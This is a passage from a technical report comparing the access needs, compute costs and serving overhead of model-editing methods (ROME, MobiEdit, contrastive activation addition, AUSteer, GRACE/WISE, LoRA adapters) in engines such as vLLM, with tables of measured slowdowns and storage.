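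This search takes about 20 times as many steps as one with true gradients. To save time, MobiEdit stops as soon as the model gives the new answer with enough confidence, and it reuses activations for the parts of the text that stay the same. It also stores most weights as 8-bit integers. In a test of edit success, ROME's score fell from 96 at full precision to 41 with 8-bit weights, while MobiEdit's fell from 86 to 80. A company that has only a compressed copy of a model may therefore struggle to find an edit with gradients, even though it has every weight.

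Lu and colleagues tested their editor, MobiEdit, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on the Redmi K60 Pro, Redmi K70 Pro and OnePlus 13 phones. They report that it used 7.1 times less memory and 15.8 times less energy than earlier editors, with 3.4 times less latency. On the K60 Pro, one edit to the Qwen model took 32 minutes and 6.2 GB of memory, compared with 76 minutes and 46 GB for ROME. In eight hours, about as long as a phone lies unused overnight, MobiEdit successfully edited 14 facts and ROME edited 5.

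The comparison favours MobiEdit in two ways. MobiEdit ran on the phone's NPU while the earlier editors ran on its CPU, so the savings in time and energy come partly from the chip. Lu and colleagues also attribute the earlier editors' high memory use to software that wasn't optimised for training only part of a model. The energy figures are also inconsistent. For Llama on the K60 Pro, the paper lists 2.10 kJ per edit against ROME's 27.01 kJ, about 13 times less. For Qwen, it lists 0.023 kJ against 25.13 kJ, more than 1,000 times less. The memory saving matters most for access, because without it the model and the search would not fit on the phone.

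### An activation edit, step by step

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) describes a standard way to make a steering vector. Contrastive activation addition starts with pairs of prompts, which anybody can write without access to the model. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For the company's problem, a question could offer a one-sentence reply to a customer as option A and a rambling reply as option B.

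The software then runs the model on each prompt and saves the residual stream at the answer letter. For a layer L, the steering vector is the average difference over all pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [a_L(question, answer with the behaviour) − a_L(question, opposite answer)],

where N is the number of pairs and a_L is the saved hidden state. Because both prompts contain the same question, most of its content cancels out. The difference between the letters A and B cancels in the average too, provided that each letter is the target answer equally often. Up to this point, the software has only read hidden states. It hasn't changed any or computed a gradient.

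Choosing the layer and the strength requires more access, because the software has to try out the edit. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at each layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 new questions. The best layer was 13 or close to it in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B version. They then tried a limited range of strengths, because larger values made the text worse.

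Such tests also show whether the vector works. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had much less effect. At a strength of 1, it slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

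To apply the finished vector, the software adds αv to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. Developers often do this with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and can replace its output. If the company used this method, the hook would have to run at every decoding step of every steered answer. Storing the vector on the server has no effect unless the serving engine adds it to the hidden states.

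Some activation edits require access to the hidden states in every request, but not in every forward pass. In the main tests of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the hook adds the vector only at the position just before the answer. If the company edited only that position, the hook would run once per request, during prefill. The edit would still affect later tokens through the KV cache, because they attend to the edited position in higher layers.

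### What it costs to find an activation edit

Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on a single GPU. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took them 10 minutes on two NVIDIA L40 GPUs. Making the vector took less time and memory because it needed no backward passes.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what AUSteer requires. This method edits at most 100 individual numbers in the hidden states instead of adding a whole vector. The researchers collected up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers for each task. The software counts how often each number in the hidden states is higher for the good answer than for the bad one. A number that is higher in 90% of pairs, or lower in 90%, gets a score of 0.9. AUSteer then multiplies each of the highest-scoring numbers by a factor that depends on its score.

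For Gemma 2 9B on one NVIDIA H100, this preparation took 14 minutes 41 seconds in total for seven tasks, including answering commonsense questions, solving maths problems and reducing toxic text. It used 18 GB of memory, the same as ordinary inference. A version of Llama 3.3 70B with 4-bit weights took about 15 minutes for a single task and used 40 GB. Feng and colleagues got similar accuracy on Gemma with 300–500 pairs, so a company could use less data and prepare the edit faster.

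These times don't include choosing how many numbers to edit and how strongly. The main experiments tried values from 1 to 100 for both settings. A quicker search on 100 examples took about 5 minutes on an H100 for one task. With the quicker search, Llama 2 7B averaged 61.03% accuracy on five tasks, compared with 61.34% after the full search. The company would have to repeat the search for each new behaviour, because the best settings varied from task to task.

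Finding an activation edit therefore usually takes little compute, and it needs little more hardware than running the model does. Preparation times for ROME and MEMIT look much longer, but using the smaller samples that Gupta and colleagues recommend removes much of the gap. A steering vector also does a different job from a ROME edit, because it changes a general behaviour rather than one fact.

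### Separating the finder from the host

How someone finds an edit doesn't determine how they must apply it. A company can find a direction for wordiness by reading hidden states, as in contrastive activation addition, and then remove that direction from the weight matrices using the identity in the previous section. Finding the direction takes only forward passes, and removing it takes a single change to the checkpoint. AUSteer's edit could also be applied to the weights if it acts at every token, because multiplying a number in a block's output by a fixed factor is the same as multiplying the corresponding row of the output matrix by that factor.

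Someone other than the model's host can find the edit. If the second company's API provider hosts an open-weight model, the company could download its own copy, find an edit there and test it thoroughly. To use the edit through the API, it would still need the provider to load the changed weights or run the hook. With a closed model, the company couldn't download a copy in which to look for an edit.

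### Editors that add a memory

Some fact editors leave the original weights alone but train or store something new beside them. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides editors into four families. Two, which include ROME and MEND, change the model's own weights. The other two keep the new knowledge in added parameters or in an external memory.

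WISE is one of the methods that add parameters. It trains a second feed-forward network to hold the new facts, and a routing step uses the activations to send each request through either the original network or the new one. GRACE uses an external memory called a codebook. While the model runs, GRACE compares the hidden state with the stored entries and, if one is close enough, replaces the layer's output with the stored value. MEMOIR, an editor from 2025, also stores facts in an added memory module and compares activation patterns to select the facts relevant to a request.

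All three therefore edit activations. But finding their edits requires gradients, as it does for ROME, and applying them requires changing the forward pass, as it does for a steering vector, so both stages need white-box access. For the new facts to appear, a host needs the original checkpoint, the memory and the code that decides when to use the memory.

Finding these edits can take longer than changing the weights. In Lu and colleagues' phone tests, a WISE edit to the Qwen model took 11,359 seconds on the K60 Pro, two and a half times as long as a ROME edit.

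The routing step also determines which requests get the new fact. After a sequence of edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Ren and colleagues found that GRACE gave the new answer to 38% of the questions used for editing, but to only 3% when they reworded the questions, the same as the unedited model. GRACE's score on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5%. The codebook seems to have protected the rest of the model by rarely responding to anything but the original wording. WISE scored only 2% on both the original and the reworded questions.

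Ren and colleagues also tested SCR, a method that retrieves stored text and adds it to the prompt. It scored 90% on both the original and the reworded questions. SCR needs no access to weights or hidden states at either stage, so an API customer could use the same approach to supply new facts.

The table lists the access that each method needs. "Temporarily" means that the software overwrites hidden states only while it searches for the edit.

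| Method | To find the edit | To apply the edit |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | Read hidden states, overwrite them temporarily, compute gradients | Overwrite one weight matrix (ROME) or several (MEMIT), once |
| MobiEdit | Read hidden states, overwrite them temporarily, measure the loss; no gradients | Overwrite one weight matrix, once |
| LOKI | Read weights and hidden states, compute gradients | Overwrite the chosen weight matrices, once |
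| Fine-tuning, merged LoRA adapter | Compute gradients on training examples | Overwrite the trained weights, once |
| Direction removed from the weights | Read hidden states | Overwrite the output matrices and the embedding table, once |
| Contrastive activation addition | Read hidden states, overwrite them temporarily to choose the layer and strength | Add a vector to the hidden states at every token after the prompt |
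| AUSteer | Read hidden states, overwrite them temporarily to choose the settings | Rescale up to 100 numbers in the hidden states while the model runs |
| GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR | Read hidden states, compute gradients | Read hidden states in each request and use the added memory when the routing step selects it |
| SCR | Collect the new facts as text | Add the relevant text to the prompt in each request |

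## How much does each slow down inference?

A merged weight edit doesn't slow inference, because the edited model does the same calculations with different numbers. An activation edit adds calculations to the forward pass. A steering vector adds so few that the slowdown should be unnoticeable, but measured slowdowns range from about 1% to more than 400%. Most of that variation comes from the software that applies the edit.

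### The extra arithmetic

The company's 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion operations to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Replacing W with W + ΔW doesn't change the matrix's shape, so the number of operations stays the same. A bias added to the checkpoint requires 4,096 additions per edited layer, which inference engines can usually do as part of the preceding matrix multiplication.

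Adding a steering vector takes 4,096 additions per layer. Doing this at all 32 layers takes 131,072 additions per token, or 0.0008% of the total operations. Removing a direction, h − (u·h)u, takes about four times as many operations as adding a vector, because the software has to compute the dot product and scale u before subtracting.

An unmerged LoRA adapter adds more computation. A square matrix W with d rows and columns has d² entries, and the adapter's two thin matrices have 2rd in total, where r is the rank. The adapter therefore increases that matrix's computation by a fraction 2r/d, or 0.4% for rank 8 and d = 4,096. For LoRA, the table is based on an adapter on every matrix in the layers, many of which aren't square.

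| Change to the company's model | Extra operations per generated token | Share of 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Merged weight edit | 0 | 0% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Steering vector at all 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.0008% |
| Direction removed at all 32 layers | 524,288 | 0.003% |
| Three-token instruction in the prompt | 1.6 million | 0.01% |
| Unmerged rank-8 LoRA adapter on every matrix | 42 million | 0.26% |
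| 100-token instruction in the prompt | 52 million | 0.33% |

An edit that shortens answers saves far more computation than it adds. Steering a 300-token answer at every layer takes 39 million additions in total. Ending the answer one token sooner saves about 400 times as many operations.

Editing activations with a fixed vector adds almost no time to each generated token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a method that instead uses a small network to compute a new shift for each token, which adds noticeable time.

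### Is a prompt just as cheap?

The company could write "be brief" in the prompt instead. Prefill stores the instruction in the KV cache, and every new token then attends to it. In each layer, the 32 attention heads compare their queries with the instruction's keys and add up its values, which takes about 16,384 operations per instruction token. Across 32 layers, a three-token instruction requires 12 times as much arithmetic as adding a steering vector at every layer, but still only 0.01% of the total.

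*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) uses a similar count to argue that prompts of 50 to 400 tokens add almost no computation in long contexts, so researchers shouldn't assume that steering is the efficient choice. But the figures have errors. The formula uses keys and values of only 64 numbers in each layer, as if the layer had a single small attention head, while each layer of the company's model has 32 query heads of 128 numbers. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which account for most of the computation.

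The published figures don't agree with each other either. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the text gives 0.0001%, the table gives 0.008%, and the formula works out at 0.014%. For the company's model, the share is about 0.11%:

| Total context | 50-token prompt, Wu's table | 50-token prompt, recomputed | 400-token prompt, Wu's table | 400-token prompt, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
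| 512 tokens | 0.20% | 0.16% | 1.56% | 1.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.008% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The argument still holds for short prompts. A long prompt adds around 1% to the time needed to generate each token, and this share falls much more slowly with context length than you would expect from Wu's table.

Prompts also take up memory. A 100-token instruction fills 12.5 MiB of KV cache in each conversation, while a set of vectors for all 32 layers takes up 256 KiB, which all conversations can share. With 32 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, the instruction accounts for about 1.3% of the data the GPU reads at each decoding step. Putting the instruction before a 200-token question also increases prefill work by half, although an engine can reuse the stored keys and values if every request starts with the same instruction.

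### CUDA graphs and eager execution

Operation counts predict that steering costs almost nothing. They leave out the time it takes to start each operation.

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying by a matrix. In eager execution, the CPU launches every kernel separately. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) counts ten kernels per layer for Qwen2.5 7B, so the model's 28 layers need 280 launches for each token. During decoding, each kernel takes so little time that a fast GPU can finish it before the CPU has launched the next.

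CUDA graphs remove most of this waiting. As *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, an engine makes one by running a normal forward pass while NVIDIA's CUDA software records the kernels, their inputs and the dependencies between kernels. The CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single command. Recording takes tens of seconds to minutes when the server starts.

Recording a graph fixes the memory addresses and the shape of the data. Engines therefore record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so 31 tokens can run in a graph made for 32 (*CoRun*, 2026). Prompts vary too much in length for this to work well, so engines commonly use graphs for decoding and eager execution for prefill.

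Forward hooks work poorly with graph replay because the GPU repeats the recorded kernels without running the model's Python code. A hook that uses Python to decide which tokens to steer would do nothing during replay. The simplest solution is to turn graphs off, but then the CPU has to launch every kernel separately, including those in unedited layers, so changing just 4,096 numbers can slow down the whole model.

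Chen measured the speedup from graphs on Qwen2.5 7B. With a single request and a context of 2,048 tokens, a decoding step on an H100 took 14.83 milliseconds without graphs and 11.78 with them, a speedup of 26%. On the much slower L4, the speedup was only 3%, because the GPU spent most of its time reading weights from memory. Larger batches also reduce the benefit. With four requests on the H100, the speedup was 11% at 2,048 tokens of context and 4% at 16,384.

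Losing CUDA graphs alone is therefore unlikely to explain slowdowns of 150% or more. Hooks also add Python work. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that hooks also make the GPU and CPU wait for each other and interfere with the compiler that optimises the model's code.

### EasySteer's measurements

EasySteer adds steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. Xu and colleagues tested it on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with the 28-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same length and any slowdown came from the steering software. The table shows tokens per second, with the loss in brackets.

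| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batched, up to 128 tokens | Batched, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 (10.6%) | 58.6 (13.6%) | 9,194 (10.3%) | 7,244 (4.2%) |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 (21.3%) | 56.8 (16.2%) | 8,991 (12.3%) | 7,074 (6.5%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 (34.4%) | 52.3 (23.0%) | 8,307 (18.9%) | 6,854 (9.4%) |

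For a single short request, steering one layer adds 1.7 milliseconds per token, and steering all 28 adds 3.9. Much of the slowdown therefore seems to be a fixed overhead from having steering switched on, rather than time spent on the additions, which would grow in proportion to the number of layers steered. Batching spreads this overhead over many requests, which helps explain why the batched losses are smaller.

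The table may also understate how much steering slows inference. The unsteered model took 14.8 milliseconds per token, although an A6000 can read the weights of a model this small in about 4 milliseconds. EasySteer's published code example turns on vLLM's eager mode, which disables CUDA graphs. If the unsteered baseline also ran in eager mode, these percentages leave out the slowdown from losing CUDA graphs.

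*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports the comparison with graphs switched on in the baseline, using four steering applications on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same shape as the company's model. EasySteer in eager mode cut throughput by 56–82% compared with ordinary vLLM and increased the average time between tokens by 148–510%. These figures are more relevant to a company that already runs vLLM with its default settings.

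Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as the older steering tools pyreft and repeng. Most of that advantage comes from vLLM's batching. For a single long request, EasySteer was only 1.6 times as fast as repeng and twice as fast as pyreft.

### Putting the edit inside the graph

ORIGAMI avoids eager execution by making the edit part of the recorded graph. Before the server starts, the operator specifies which layers to read or change and what to calculate there. ORIGAMI then inserts GPU kernels for these steps into the model's forward pass, and vLLM records them with the rest of the pass.

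This works even for conditional edits. In one application, which is meant to make the model refuse certain requests, a kernel at layer 12 compares the hidden state with a condition vector and writes the result to a fixed place in GPU memory. Kernels at layers 15 to 23 read the result and add the refusal vector only if the test succeeded. The CPU doesn't take part in the decision, so the graph can run without interruption.

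Blum and colleagues tested nine applications on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. The applications included plain steering, conditional steering and probes, which only read hidden states. To keep each server fully loaded, they sent it 250 prompts without limiting the rate. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Steering every layer reduced it the most, and probes at a single layer were among the applications that reduced it least.

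Qwen3 8B ran slightly faster with some applications than without them, which the researchers traced to a change in memory layout, so differences of a fraction of a percent mean little. Slowdowns do add up, though, and with six applications active at once on Llama 3.1 8B, throughput was 9.7% lower than with ordinary vLLM.

The researchers also compared ORIGAMI with NNsight and TransformerLens, two tools that give researchers flexible access to a model's internals and run in eager mode. For steering a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average time between tokens rose by:

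- 1.2% with ORIGAMI
- 154% with NNsight
- 443% with TransformerLens

Blum and colleagues built the winning system, and they ran TransformerLens only once. But EasySteer provides separate evidence that the CUDA graph causes the difference. EasySteer can now run simple steering vectors inside the full graph, with overhead about as low as ORIGAMI's. For more complex edits, it splits the graph into pieces and runs Python code between them, which reduced throughput by up to 39%.

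### Reading hidden states is a different job

Many tools only read hidden states, for example to detect harmful requests or likely errors, without changing the answer. Reading slows inference mainly because data has to be moved off the GPU, so measurements of reading can't be used to estimate how much steering would slow it.

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which reads hidden states without breaking CUDA graphs. A kernel inside the graph copies the chosen data to a separate buffer on the GPU, and the CPU collects it later. This added 0.4–6.8% to processing time for offline batches and about 6% on average for a live server under moderate load. If the model produces data faster than the connection to the CPU can carry it, the software must either slow the model down or discard some of the data.

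vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for vLLM, can both read and steer. Its developers measured reading, by saving the hidden states of every token at one layer while OPT-30B wrote 1,000 answers. This made generation about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM. The figure doesn't apply to steering, which has no need to send thousands of hidden states to the CPU.

Attention scores, which show how strongly each token attends to earlier ones, are harder to read because fast attention kernels calculate them in small blocks and never store the full set. Blum and colleagues modified such a kernel to save only the high scores, which increased the time between tokens by 4.9% on long prompts. Calculating the scores a second time instead increased it by 22.7%.

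IBM's vLLM Hook supports both reading activations ("passive programming") and steering them ("active programming"). *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 version builds both into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default, which leaves only a small decoding overhead. Users can still install ordinary forward hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) gives timings from earlier demonstrations. Phi-3-mini took 2.67 and 2.71 seconds in two runs on vLLM, one with steering and one without. Steering with Hugging Face's Transformers library took 25.1 seconds. In a reading task, using attention to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input by an attacker) added about 1% to the runtime, while asking the language model to check the input in a second call added 9%. These are single demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how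 a busy server would perform.

### Do serving engines support steering themselves?

Ko and colleagues write that vLLM itself still didn't let users change important internal states in November 2026. Ko and Chen's list of what vLLM supports includes LoRA adapters and reading hidden states, but not changing activations. According to the project page of IBM's *vLLM.hook*, vLLM's own method for reading hidden states requires loading an extra draft model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

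There is less evidence about SGLang, another popular serving engine. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that vLLM and SGLang both offer only limited ways to extract internal data or add plug-ins. The company will therefore probably need an add-on such as EasySteer or vLLM Hook for activation edits, though not for merged weight edits, and would need to check that the add-on works with its version of the engine.

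### Sparse autoencoders cost more

A sparse autoencoder multiplies each hidden state by a large matrix to determine which features are active. For the company's model, a dictionary of 32,768 features would need a matrix of 134 million numbers. Using it at one layer would take about 268 million operations per token, or 1.7% of the model's total. That is about 2,000 times as many as steering all 32 layers with fixed vectors.

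Blum and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders inside the CUDA graph on four models. Running one autoencoder increased the average time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%. Running autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. These autoencoders only read features, and changing a feature would add a little more work because the software would have to convert the change back into a hidden state.

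The memory that autoencoders occupy can slow inference more than their calculations do. With Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, which the server could otherwise have used for the KV cache. When the researchers stopped the autoencoders' calculations, the server completed requests 12% faster. Returning the memory to the cache increased speed by a further 20%, and the number of requests running at once rose from 35 to about 50. Each request in this test had 6,000 tokens of input and 6,000 of output, so the cache needed more memory than usual.

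An operator who only wants to strengthen one feature can avoid nearly all of this slowdown. Each feature has its own direction in the autoencoder's output matrix, and EasySteer can use that direction as an ordinary steering vector, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run during inference. But without the autoencoder, the software can't measure how active the feature already is, so it adds the same amount every time.

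### How much of the penalty is unavoidable?

Even inside a CUDA graph, steering a single layer slowed inference by about 1.2%, tens of thousands of times more than the additions alone would. Memory traffic probably explains part of this. If the addition runs as a separate kernel, the GPU has to read each hidden state from memory and write it back. For the company's model, that moves 16 KiB per token per layer. Steering all 32 layers for a batch of 256 requests moves 128 MiB per decoding step, equal to 0.8% of the size of the model's weights.

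An inserted kernel can also interfere with fusion, in which an engine combines neighbouring operations into one kernel to avoid storing the results in between. Blum et al. and Yu et al. both describe this problem. A specially written kernel could remove part of the remaining 1% by combining the steering addition with the operation next to it.

Nearly all of the slowdown from a fixed steering vector is avoidable, because the increases of 154% and 443% come from how the tools run the model. The same edit can slow inference by only about 1%. Sparse autoencoders and unmerged LoRA adapters, however, add matrix multiplications that better software can speed up but not remove.

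The company could also restrict an activation edit to the prompt, an approach that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) studies. The edit then acts only during prefill, which engines often run eagerly anyway. They could still use CUDA graphs for decoding, unless the steering software turns them off for both phases.

An edit meant to shorten answers saves time only if they shrink enough to make up for slower decoding. If steering adds 1.2% to the time per token, a 300-token answer has to shrink to 296 tokens to reach the customer sooner. If it adds 154%, the answer has to shrink to 118 tokens.

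## What does it cost to serve many different edits from one model?

Suppose the company starts hosting its 8-billion-parameter model for 100 customers who each want different behaviour, such as short answers, a formal tone or more cautious advice. It could merge each customer's edit into a separate checkpoint, or run one copy of the base model and keep a LoRA adapter or steering vector for each customer. Merging is the cheapest option for one customer but by far the most expensive for 100.

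### Storage

A 16-bit checkpoint takes up 16 GB, so 100 of them take up 1,600 GB. With adapters, the host needs only the base model and 100 small files. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes this saving as the reason LoRA suits hosts with many tasks. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, which take up 131 KB. Adapters on every matrix in all 32 layers take up 42 MB in total. A steering vector takes up 8 KB per layer.

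| Design | Per customer | 100 customers, including the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoints | 16 GB | 1,600 GB |
| Rank-8 adapters on every matrix | 42 MB | 20.2 GB |
| Steering vectors at all 32 layers | 262 KB | 16.03 GB |
| Steering vectors at one layer | 8 KB | 16.001 GB |

An 80 GB GPU can hold four of the checkpoints with 16 GB left for the KV cache, so keeping all 100 loaded would take at least 25 GPUs. Either of the other designs fits on one GPU, although heavy traffic might require more.

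Adapters get much larger with higher ranks and with some architectures. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) puts a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3 8B at 0.21 GB, so 100 of them would take up more memory than the model. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. An adapter for Qwen3 30B has separate matrices for each of the 128 experts and takes up 6.18 GB, so 100 of them would need 618 GB, ten times as much as the model. A steering vector doesn't grow with the number of experts, because they all write to the same residual stream.

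Li and Voigt (2026), in *LoRAForge*, compressed 85 trained adapters, keeping about 7.7% of their parameters, and average scores fell by at most 1.2 points out of 100. They warn that smaller adapters don't automatically run faster, since general-purpose kernels may not take advantage of the lower rank.

### Separate checkpoints divide the traffic

Separate checkpoints also lose most of the benefit of batching, because only requests for the same checkpoint can share one read of the weights. If 256 requests share one base model, the GPU reads 16 GB to produce 256 tokens, or 63 MB per token. If the same requests are spread evenly over 100 checkpoints, each checkpoint has only two or three requests to batch, and the GPUs read 6.25 GB per token.

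In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that increasing a batch from 1 to 32 requests lengthened a decoding step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short sequences, and from 17 to 34 for longer ones. If 32 short requests each needed a different checkpoint, one GPU running them in turn would take about 350 milliseconds in total to produce one token for each request, instead of 13.

Another test used a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. vLLM, which at the time could only batch requests for the same model, produced 457 tokens per second when every request used the base model, but only 21 to 25 when the requests were for different fine-tuned versions, even though the test left out the time spent switching between versions. Punica, which can batch requests for different adapters, produced 441 to 446 tokens per second however the requests were distributed.

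*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared merged checkpoints with adapters on a single 80 GB GPU. Five merged copies of Llama 7B handled 2.04 requests per second in total, while one base model with five rank-8 adapters handled 8.05. The GPU ran out of memory with 100 merged copies, but S-LoRA handled 7.61 requests per second with 2,000 adapters. Throughput barely fell because only adapters with requests in the current batch have to be on the GPU. The others can stay in the server's main memory, and Chen and colleagues found that loading one from there took about 2 milliseconds.

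The host could instead keep one copy of the model and merge each customer's adapter into it in turn, unmerging one before merging the next. Sheng and colleagues also tested this approach. With only one adapter, merging was faster than calculating the adapter's effect separately, but performance declined with more than two, mainly because the GPU was underused during each switch.

### How one batch carries different edits

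A serving engine stacks the tokens of all current requests into one matrix, with a row for each token. Suppose customer A has just sent a five-token prompt, while customers B and C are each waiting for the next token of an answer. The matrix has seven rows:

- rows 0 to 4 belong to A
- row 5 belongs to B
- row 6 belongs to C

The engine records where each request's rows begin and which request they belong to. Steering software can use this record to add B's vector only to row 5. It has to read the record again at every step, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

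ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues' system for putting activation edits inside the CUDA graph, uses a table of bits (a bitmask) to control which applications may act on which requests. The table has one bit for each combination of request and application. It stays at a fixed place in GPU memory, and ORIGAMI refills it before every step. Each application's kernel reads its bits to find the rows it should change, so the recorded graph can stay the same while the batch changes.

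LoRA adapters need a different kind of kernel, because each customer's rows have to be multiplied by different matrices. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), early systems launched a separate kernel for each request, which lost the benefit of batching. Punica splits the calculation instead. For an input x and customer i, the output is

xW + xAᵢBᵢ,

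where W is the shared weight matrix and AᵢBᵢ is the customer's low-rank change. The GPU calculates xW for the whole batch at once. Punica's kernel then groups the rows by adapter and processes all the groups together, first multiplying by the A matrices and then by the B matrices. S-LoRA extended these kernels to adapters of different ranks. It also stores adapters and the KV cache in a shared pool of memory, so that either can use space the other doesn't need.

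The same approach would suit 100 steering vectors. Blum and colleagues point out that LoRA adapters share the same logic and differ only in their data. The same is true of plain steering vectors added at the same layer. The host could store the vectors in a table and use one kernel that looks up the right vector for each row. Running 100 separate ORIGAMI applications would instead launch 100 kernels at each edited layer.

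Steering vectors would also need much less memory traffic than adapters. If all 100 customers have requests in the batch, the GPU reads up to 26 MB of vectors per decoding step, or 0.16% of the size of the model's weights. With 100 rank-8 adapters, it reads 4.2 GB, or 26%. These are estimates based on file sizes. ORIGAMI tested only six applications at once, so it doesn't show how a server would perform with 100 different vectors.

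### Multi-adapter serving in 2026

Modern engines can batch requests for different adapters, but they still slow down as the number of different adapters in a batch grows. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.30, which was released in September 2026 and still uses kernels derived from Punica's. They kept the batch at 256 requests on an H100 and increased the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The time per decoding step rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for Mistral 7B, and from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 3B.

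This doesn't necessarily contradict Punica's results, in which the mix of adapters made little difference. Punica limited batches to 32 requests, which meant far fewer adapters could be active at once.

Part of the slowdown occurs because vLLM launches enough GPU blocks for every adapter to process the entire batch. If a block handles 16 rows, each adapter gets 16 blocks for a batch of 256. If that batch contains two requests for each of 128 adapters, each adapter needs only one block, and its other 15 start and stop without multiplying anything.

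LoRazor matches the number of blocks more closely to the number of requests for each adapter. Together with better-tuned block sizes, this raised throughput with 128 adapters to 2.33 times vLLM's for the Llama model and 2.44 times for Mistral, without skipping any adapter calculations. vLLM also ran faster when 24 of the adapters received about 80% of the requests than when requests were evenly divided, because fewer adapters were active in each batch. A host whose customers are unequally active should therefore see a smaller slowdown than in the tests with evenly divided requests.

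LoRazor can also stop using a request's adapter partway through the answer and let the base model finish. Li and colleagues tested both techniques together on maths, database queries, and medical and science questions. Throughput reached 2.56 and 3.02 times vLLM's, while accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points on average. Dropping the adapter early may work poorly if it is meant to shorten answers, because it has to influence when the model stops.

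Large adapters also cause delays when they don't all fit on the GPUs. In *InfiniLoRA*, Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each for the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B. When only a small share fitted in GPU memory, at least one request in 20 waited hundreds of seconds for its first token after prefill. Requests for missing adapters had to queue until other requests finished, so the GPUs also ran smaller batches than they could handle. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to a separate server that several copies of the model share. On average, it handled 3.05 times as many requests within the same time limits.

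### Switching edits on and off

ORIGAMI can switch an edit on or off in microseconds by enabling or disabling the edit's kernels in the recorded CUDA graph. Without this feature, an operator who wants to keep CUDA graphs has to restart vLLM to make the switch. Blum and colleagues found that a restart took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B, with about 70% of that time spent recording graphs. The server answers no requests while it restarts, and unfinished requests lose their KV caches.

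Starting a server for another checkpoint takes a similar amount of time. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) measured 20.3 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on an H100. Loading the weights took only about a second, because the files were already in the server's main memory. Most of the rest was spent preparing the software and the GPU. A customer who sends a request to a rarely used model could wait 20 seconds or more for an answer, unless the host keeps that checkpoint running.

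Blum and colleagues ran six applications at once and switched one off every 200 seconds while the server kept working. Throughput rose from 6,815 tokens per second with all six on to 7,435 with all six off, so running all six reduced throughput by 8.3%, slightly less than the 9.7% the researchers report. With every application off, throughput matched ordinary vLLM's, so applications that were installed but inactive did not measurably slow the server.

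This result helps less when 100 customers are busy at the same time. An inactive application adds no overhead because its kernels never launch. If one customer in the batch uses an application, its kernels run and check the bits for every request. The host can switch off an edit that nobody is using, such as one for a customer whose offices are closed, but at peak times most edits may be active.

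ORIGAMI also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different applications or check whether custom kernels are safe to run in a CUDA graph. These gaps matter if customers supply their own code, but less so if they supply only vectors and the host writes the kernel that adds them.

### Shared prompts and the KV cache

Suppose all 100 customers' requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions and product information. An engine can process these once and reuse their keys and values for every request, a technique called prefix caching. This is unsafe if the edits act on the shared tokens.

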